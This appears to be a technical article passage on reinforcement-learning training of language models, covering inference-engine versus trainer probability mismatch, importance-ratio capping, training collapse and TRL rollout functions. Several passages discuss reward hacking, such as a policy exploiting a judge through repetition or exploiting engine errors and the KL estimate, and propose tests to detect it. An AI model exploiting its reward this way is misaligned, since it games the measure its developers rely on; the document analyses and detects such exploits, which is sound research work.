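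Motwani and colleagues attribute the extra repetition to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a judge that doesn't detect repeated wording. But such a judge would give a story the same score with or without the repetition, so adding more would earn no extra reward. Either the judge rewarded the repeated phrases, perhaps as vivid detail or emotional emphasis, or repetition increased as a side effect of falling entropy. Deleting the repeated phrases and rescoring the stories, as Hu and colleagues did with caption fragments, would show whether the phrases earned any reward.

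It is also unclear which part of the new method reduced repetition, because the published repetition scores cover only the three models in the table, not versions with one change at a time. Pairwise rewards keep the differences between stories large even when all of them score well. Two stories with absolute scores of 0.94 and 0.96 get advantages of only −0.01 and +0.01 in a group of two, whereas a direct comparison gives −0.5 and +0.5. But if the judge favoured repetition, pairwise comparison would amplify that preference too. The new criteria may have mattered more, because they change what the judge rewards before the policy has fully exploited the old ones.

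Length division in the loss can't explain the repetition, since Motwani and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which omits it. The generation function is harder to rule out as a cause. They sampled rollouts with top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20, and their listed training settings include no matching filter in the loss. Wang and colleagues showed that an uncorrected filter can lower entropy by itself, which could make stories more repetitive. Both methods used the same filter, so it can't by itself account for the gap between 13.58 and 7.52, but it may have contributed to the rise from 11.51 to 13.58.

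Under plain sampling, a stray token could be a rare accident, but these settings filter out improbable tokens. If Motwani and colleagues generated the flawed stories under these settings, training had made the stray tokens likely at those points.

If the model trained on the fixed rubric still gets a higher reward than the starting model under plain sampling, the judge is at fault. Testing whether the filter contributed to the repetition would require rerunning the fixed-rubric training with plain sampling.

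## Separate inference engines and custom rollout functions

A generation function can depart from plain sampling even when every setting is neutral, because most large training systems now run the same model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts, and a training framework such as FSDP or Megatron then runs the same tokens through the same weights to compute probabilities and gradients. The two programs usually assign a token slightly different probabilities, and occasionally very different ones.

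Training setups use a separate inference engine for speed. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts generation at roughly 70% of training time. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, inference engines are designed to maximise tokens per second, while training frameworks prioritise numerical precision.

### Why the same weights give two probabilities

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its value. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Adding 1 to 256 in BF16 gives 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258. Kernels, the low-level routines that run on the GPU, usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller, but they still add in different orders. The inference engine also generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes the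 whole response at once.

Mixture-of-experts models magnify these errors. Each layer sends a token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts are used. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs' outputs token by token. The differences stayed close to zero in an ordinary model. Most were also small in a mixture-of-experts model, but a few were very large. Large differences were more common for tokens that the two programs had sent through different experts at more layers.

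Deliberately quantising the engine's weights widens the gap between the engine and the trainer. The engine stores the weights in eight or even four bits to generate faster, while the trainer keeps the 16-bit originals.

In *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0, the largest possible difference. They first suspected vLLM, which at the time could not return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, and patched it to do so. Yao's later lecture slides show a maximum difference of 1.0 for two models, with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

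### From one token to a thousand

Suppose that vLLM samples "great" after "This film was" with a probability of 0.640, and the trainer computes 0.644. The importance ratio is 0.644 / 0.640, or 1.00625. An error of this size hardly matters for one token, but the ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each token in a 1,000-token response had this ratio, the product would be about 508.

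Real errors are positive for some tokens and negative for others, so they mostly cancel. If they are independent and of this typical size, the product usually lies between 0.82 and 1.22 for 1,000 tokens, and between 0.33 and 3.05 for 32,000. But a single bad token can outweigh all the others. If the engine samples a token at a probability of 0.0001 and the trainer assigns it 0.02, the product is multiplied by 200. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes token ratios that compound over long sequences until the variance explodes.

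Such uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. As a fraction of the batch, it is the square of the average ratio divided by the average squared ratio, which equals 1 when all ratios are the same. With the small independent errors above, it is 96% for responses of 1,000 tokens and 29% for responses of 32,000. A group of 64 of the longer responses would be equivalent to about 18 equally weighted ones.

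### Training runs that collapse

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems. Around step 300, the gap between the two programs' probabilities began to grow and accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. Their measure of the gap, as printed, adds up differences over a response, so longer responses alone can raise it. But the average response had already grown from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, so length alone doesn't explain the increase 200 steps later.

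Quantised rollouts can make the collapse happen earlier. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base in BF16 on rollouts from an eight-bit (FP8) copy. By iteration 30, the model trained with GRPO scored lower on all five benchmarks than it had before training. The model trained with their own method, P3O, stayed above its pre-training scores. P3O caps each token's weight at the current batch's effective sample size, computed over tokens, and pulls the policy more strongly towards the engine's distribution as the effective sample size falls.

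### Capping or discarding the ratios

PPO and GRPO implementations usually compute both probabilities in the importance ratio with the trainer, so the ratio starts at 1 even if the engine's probabilities differ. A correction for this mismatch multiplies each token's update by a second ratio, the trainer's probability before the update divided by the engine's. The two ratios should stay separate because the mismatch would otherwise affect clipping. If the trainer's probability is already 1.3 times the engine's, clipping the combined ratio at 1.2 blocks an increase in the token's probability before the policy has changed.

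The exact second ratio removes the bias but lets a few tokens dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed, caps it at a constant. Masked importance sampling sets it to zero outside a chosen range. Yu and colleagues' calibrated method lowers the cap for tokens that the trainer considers likely. With p as the trainer's probability, the cap is

1 + λ(1 − p)

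where λ is a constant that the developer chooses. The invented tokens below show the three rules with a fixed cap of 2, a permitted range of 0.5 to 2, and a λ of 1.

| Engine's probability | Trainer's probability | Exact ratio | Truncated | Masked | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.640 | 0.644 | 1.006 | 1.006 | 1.006 | 1.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 | 2 | 0 | 1.98 |
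| 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.01 |

The bottom row is the reason for the calibrated cap. Odds of 0.60 to 0.40 and odds of 0.99 to 0.01 differ by a factor of 66, so the programs disagree badly, yet the ratio is only 1.65 because no probability can exceed 1. Yu and colleagues write the ratio as

ratio = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. In their measurements, the spread of ε hardly depended on how confident the model was. The same numerical error therefore produces a large ratio for an unlikely token and a small one for a likely token, so a fixed cap acts mainly on unlikely tokens. The calibrated cap treats an error of a given size the same way for both.

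Their measurements also show why exact correction is dangerous. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, their upper bound on the error of the exact update was more than twenty times the bound for an uncorrected update. The calibrated method had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. For tokens with a probability close to 1, however, its cap becomes tighter than the rounding of the stored log-probabilities, so it starts to cut rounding errors. Setting a floor of 0.005 on 1 − p in the formula fixed this and raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 34.8%.

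A correction can weight each token separately or give the whole response one weight. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* presents the argument for weighting whole responses. A token's ratio corrects the choice of that token given the preceding text, but not how often the engine produces that text. The product of the ratios over the whole response corrects both, but has much higher variance. Although weighting whole responses is sounder in theory, only token-by-token truncation prevented the collapse among the corrections Zhang and colleagues tried. Most of the others delayed the collapse, but it was eventually more complete than without a correction.

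Truncated importance sampling nevertheless has support beyond its inventors' first experiment. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports better training both in BF16 and with heavily quantised rollouts, and Hugging Face's TRL uses it by default when vLLM generates the text. TRL also allows a lower limit on the ratio, which raises very small ratios. Yu and colleagues found that raising small ratios reduced held-out accuracy. This makes sense because a small ratio means the engine was far more likely to draw the token than the trainer's policy was. For the tokens with a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP, the exact ratio is 0, so any lower limit above 0 puts them back into the update.

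### Changing the updates or the engine

Zhang and colleagues doubt that rounding alone explains the collapse, because using a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶ with the same two programs also suppressed the mismatch. If the mismatch were a fixed property of the arithmetic, the size of the updates should not affect it. They suggest that noisy updates move the weights into a region where small numerical errors have larger effects, which makes later updates even noisier.

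The researchers lower the learning rate when collapse is likely. They use a surge in response length as the warning, rather than the number of passes through the data, because a run on a quarter of the problems collapsed even later than a run on all of them. Their theoretical bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. The learning rate halves at a fixed interval, set to 1.8 times the step at which length surged, until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The first halving came at step 204 for the four-billion-parameter model and step 160 for an eight-billion-parameter one. Both runs became stable and reached higher peak accuracy. The factor of 1.8 came from the researchers' own experiments, so another model or task may need a different one.

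Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, object to the target of the updates. Users receive text from the inference engine, so training should improve the engine's version of the policy. Write J for average reward, μ for the engine's policy and π for the trainer's. Then

J(μ new) − J(μ old) = [J(μ new) − J(π new)] + [J(π new) − J(μ old)]

The usual update is meant to improve π, but the first bracket can cancel the gain. Suppose the trainer's policy improves from 0.50 to 0.53 while the engine's deficit grows from 0.02 to 0.06. The model that users see then falls from 0.48 to 0.47.

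Liang and colleagues make a truncated update, load the new weights into the engine, and generate validation responses to estimate the first bracket. If the estimate is too far below zero, they restore the old weights. They tested this with FP8 rollouts on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, average accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| Masked importance sampling | 63.4% | 51.7% |
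| Learning-rate decay | 65.7% | 52.2% |
| Update and acceptance test | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The gaps in accuracy are small, so the stronger evidence is that only the last method avoided a collapse or sharp decline as training continued. Over the period compared, the run with random rejection discarded 67% of updates and still collapsed, while the run with the acceptance test discarded 53.5% and stayed stable. The test needs good updates to choose from. Combining it with ordinary GRPO updates instead of truncated ones gave an average accuracy of only 62.8% on the larger model.

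Gu and colleagues change the trainer to resemble the quantised engine. The trainer keeps its weights in BF16 but converts them to low precision to compute probabilities, with the same kind of arithmetic as the engine. It computes gradients in full precision. In the table, the engine stores its weights in four bits except in the BF16 column. The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | BF16 rollouts | Quantised rollouts only | Quantised rollouts and matching trainer |
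|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 52.1 | 45.7 | 51.2 |

On the 30-billion-parameter model, training with quantised rollouts alone was 1.4 times as fast as training with BF16 rollouts, and adding the matching trainer reduced the speedup only to 1.3 times. The eight-billion-parameter runs in the first two columns already used truncated importance sampling, so capping the importance ratios didn't make up for four-bit rollouts.

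The results in the last column also use a new objective, so matching the trainer may not account for the whole recovery. Gu and colleagues added this objective because quantised models sometimes produced a garbled token deep into a long response and then kept repeating themselves. Because these tokens are improbable, a small change in their probability changes the ratio a lot. A rise from 0.02 to 0.05 gives a ratio of 2.5, while a rise from 0.77 to 0.80 gives 1.04. When the advantage is negative, PPO's clipping sets no upper limit on the ratio, so a few garbled tokens can dominate the update. The new objective adds that limit and drops a whole response if its average ratio is out of range.

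Making the two programs produce bitwise identical results would remove the cause of the problem, but Gu and colleagues report that the kernels this requires run about half as fast on average.

### Five diagnoses

| Source | Main diagnosis | Remedy | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | The engine samples from a different distribution | Cap each token's ratio | Did not rescue Gu and colleagues' four-bit runs |
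| Zhang and colleagues | Noisy updates make the mismatch grow | Lower the learning rate after length surges | Runs still declined in Liang and colleagues' FP8 tests |
| Liang and colleagues | Updates improve the wrong policy | Test each update in the engine | Needs extra rollouts after every update |
| Gu and colleagues | The trainer does not share the engine's quantisation | Compute the trainer's probabilities in low precision | Comparison also changed the objective |
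| Yu and colleagues | A few extreme disagreements dominate | Cap depends on the token's probability | Main results cover only mixture-of-experts models |

These diagnoses are partly compatible, since rounding can start the mismatch and training can then enlarge it. It is still unclear what grows during training. Under Yu and colleagues' formula, the ratios can spread out without any increase in numerical error if the policy becomes less certain of its tokens. Zhang and colleagues' explanation requires the weights to become more sensitive to error. Researchers could distinguish the two by running an early and a late checkpoint over the same responses in both programs and comparing ε instead of the ratio. A larger ε at the late checkpoint would mean that the weights have become more sensitive; otherwise, the change lies in the text or in the policy's confidence.

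### Exploited or only harmed?

None of these experiments shows a policy exploiting the gap. Zhang and colleagues report that reward and accuracy fall together when training collapses. A decoder exploit would raise the reward. On this evidence, biased and noisy updates cause the collapses.

An exploit is possible in principle because the scorer receives only the engine's text. If the engine's errors favoured correct answers in certain contexts, training could reinforce whatever leads to those contexts. A KL penalty would offer another route. Its estimate is KL(μ, ref) − KL(μ, π), as it was for the minimum-length rule, so disagreement between engine and trainer lowers the penalty. For the small errors in the earlier example, the gain is about 0.02 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is negligible at ordinary settings. A token with a probability of 1 in the engine and one in a million in the trainer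 would contribute −13.8 nats. But GRPO still collapsed when Fakoor and colleagues used no KL penalty against a reference model, so the penalty cannot explain that collapse.

A direct test would sample from the same checkpoint in both the inference engine and the trainer, with the same prompts and scorer. Suppose reward in the engine rises from 0.40 to 0.60 during training. If responses sampled with the trainer's probabilities improve from 0.40 to 0.59, the policy itself has improved. If they improve only to 0.45, three quarters of the gain depends on the engine. Sampling with the trainer is slow, but a few hundred responses at a few checkpoints would be enough to detect a difference that large.

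Liang and colleagues estimate the difference in reward between the programs, J(μ) − J(π), but only by reweighting responses from the engine. Their estimate rose during training. An exploit would make it rise, but so would a negative difference shrinking toward zero.

A second experiment could replace the engine's errors with random noise of equal size, redrawn at each step so that the policy can't learn to exploit it. If training collapsed just as often, biased or noisy updates would be enough to explain the collapses.

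Even a positive result would need careful interpretation. If a policy adapts to an eight-bit engine and a company serves it on the same engine, users get the benefit the policy was rewarded for. The gain would be lost only if the company served the weights in another program or at another precision.

### What a rollout function has to return

An agent's rollout contains text that the policy did not generate. For example, the policy might generate a search query, receive a page of results, and then continue generating. Von Werra's `respond_to_batch` returned only response tokens, which was enough when the policy had generated all of them. For an agent, the trainer also needs the exact token ids, the probabilities used for sampling, and a mask that separates the policy's tokens from the rest.

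TRL now provides two ways to produce such rollouts. A developer can write a rollout function that takes the prompts and the trainer. According to Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, this function must return the prompt's token ids, the completion's token ids and the log-probabilities. The developer can instead give the trainer an environment and let TRL run the loop, as Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes for release 1.12.0. TRL generates text, finds and executes any tool calls, appends the results and generates again until the model stops calling tools or reaches the length limit.

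**Token ids.** Passing text between the steps and tokenising it again for the trainer can change the tokens, because several token sequences can spell the same string and a tokeniser always returns the same one. Hugging Face's example trains a model to play Wordle, a word-guessing game, with guesses in the form "[crane]". Suppose the policy generates this guess as four tokens, and the tokeniser encodes the decoded text as three. This illustration uses invented probabilities and assumes that the engine and trainer compute the same probabilities for the same tokens.

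| Position | Sampled token | Sampling probability | Token after re-encoding | Trainer's probability | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [ | 0.98 | [ | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | cr | 0.03 | crane | 0.25 | 8.33 |
| 3 | ane | 0.60 | ] | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| 4 | ] | 0.99 | – | – | – |

The true ratio is 1 at every position. After re-encoding, the trainer credits "crane", a token the policy never sampled. If the response continues after the guess, the shift also makes the trainer compare each later token with the wrong probability. Decoding may also drop special tokens such as EOS. The safe method is to keep the sampled ids, tokenise only the new text from the tool, and append the result.

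**Sampling probabilities.** The log-probabilities must describe the distribution the engine sampled from, after temperature and any filter. Hugging Face's Wordle example starts a separate vLLM server with the `processed_logprobs` setting for this purpose. Log-probabilities from before the filter can make a mismatched sampler appear to match perfectly, as the section on filters explained.

Tool results must stay in the context because the policy's next tokens depend on them, but they should be masked out of the loss. Otherwise, every successful episode would train the policy to write search results or game feedback itself. Including tool results would also distort any importance-sampling correction computed over the whole response. If the rollout code records a probability of 1 for each token of a 50-token tool result, and the trainer gives those tokens 0.1 on average, the product of their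 ratios is about 10⁻⁵⁰ and the episode contributes almost nothing to the update. In a KL estimate, tool tokens would act like padding, giving the policy a bonus for assigning them low probability.

TRL requires three fields from a custom rollout function, and a mask is not one of them. TRL forwards extra fields to the reward functions, so a developer who returns a mask should confirm that it also reaches the loss.

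TRL's environment loop counts both tool results and the policy's own tokens toward the length limit, but the logged average length includes only the policy's tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, an agent that writes 300 tokens and receives 724 from its tools reaches the limit, but only 300 tokens count toward the logged average. The problem is visible in the logged share of truncated completions.

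In the Wordle example, the environment gives a reward of 1 for a win and keeps that reward until the episode ends. A guess after the win only returns the message "Game over." Hugging Face says that the model learns to stop calling the tool at this signal, but the printed reward is the same whether the model stops or keeps guessing until the limit. A developer who wants the model to stop promptly has to reward stopping or penalize extra calls.

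### Checks for any generation function

Before the first update, the trainer can **recompute the sampled log-probabilities** from the stored token ids and compare them with the engine's. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* that production engines return probabilities for only the most probable tokens at each position, so whole distributions usually can't be compared exactly. Comparing the sampled tokens is enough to find many faults. The table applies this check to the four-token film example from the first section.

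| Sampling in the engine | Average ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5, ignored by the trainer | 1 | 0.52 |
| Top-k with k = 2, ignored by the trainer | 0.88 | 1 |

Over many samples, the average ratio equals the probability that the trainer's policy gives to tokens the engine can draw. Filtering or forbidding tokens lowers this average. A temperature mismatch leaves it at 1 but makes the ratios uneven, which lowers the effective sample size, so a developer needs both the average and the effective sample size. Swift's *Training Inference Mismatch* documents a setting that logs both without applying a correction, and NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* includes a function that measures the error for each response and can mask those with the largest errors. A few extreme ratios in a mixture-of-experts model may come from routing differences. Large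 ratios throughout a response more likely indicate shifted positions or changed token ids.

**Developers can check for a negative KL estimate before the first update.** The policy and the reference model are still identical, so if the trainer scores both, the estimate should be zero for every token, apart from rounding. Any other value means the code treats the two models differently, for instance by dividing only one model's logits by the temperature. A zero estimate doesn't show that the generation function is correct, because the minimum-length bonus appears only once the models differ. To detect the bonus before training, a developer can raise the EOS logit in a copy of the model and generate with that copy. Plain sampling then gives a positive estimate on average, whereas each forced token contributes a negative amount.

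A developer should print a few dozen rollouts as token ids, with special tokens visible, alongside the loss mask and the exact string the scorer received. This shows whether the response starts where the prompt ends, whether the first EOS is inside the mask, and whether the scorer's text ends before the policy's output does. The sample should include the highest-scoring rollouts, where an exploit would appear first, and some that reached the length limit.

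Rerunning the evaluation with plain sampling, on both the starting model and the trained one, is the test for a decoder exploit described in the first section. If the system uses a separate inference engine, the rerun should also use full precision and preferably a different program. If much of the trained model's gain disappears, repeating the evaluation with one setting changed at a time shows which part of the code was responsible.
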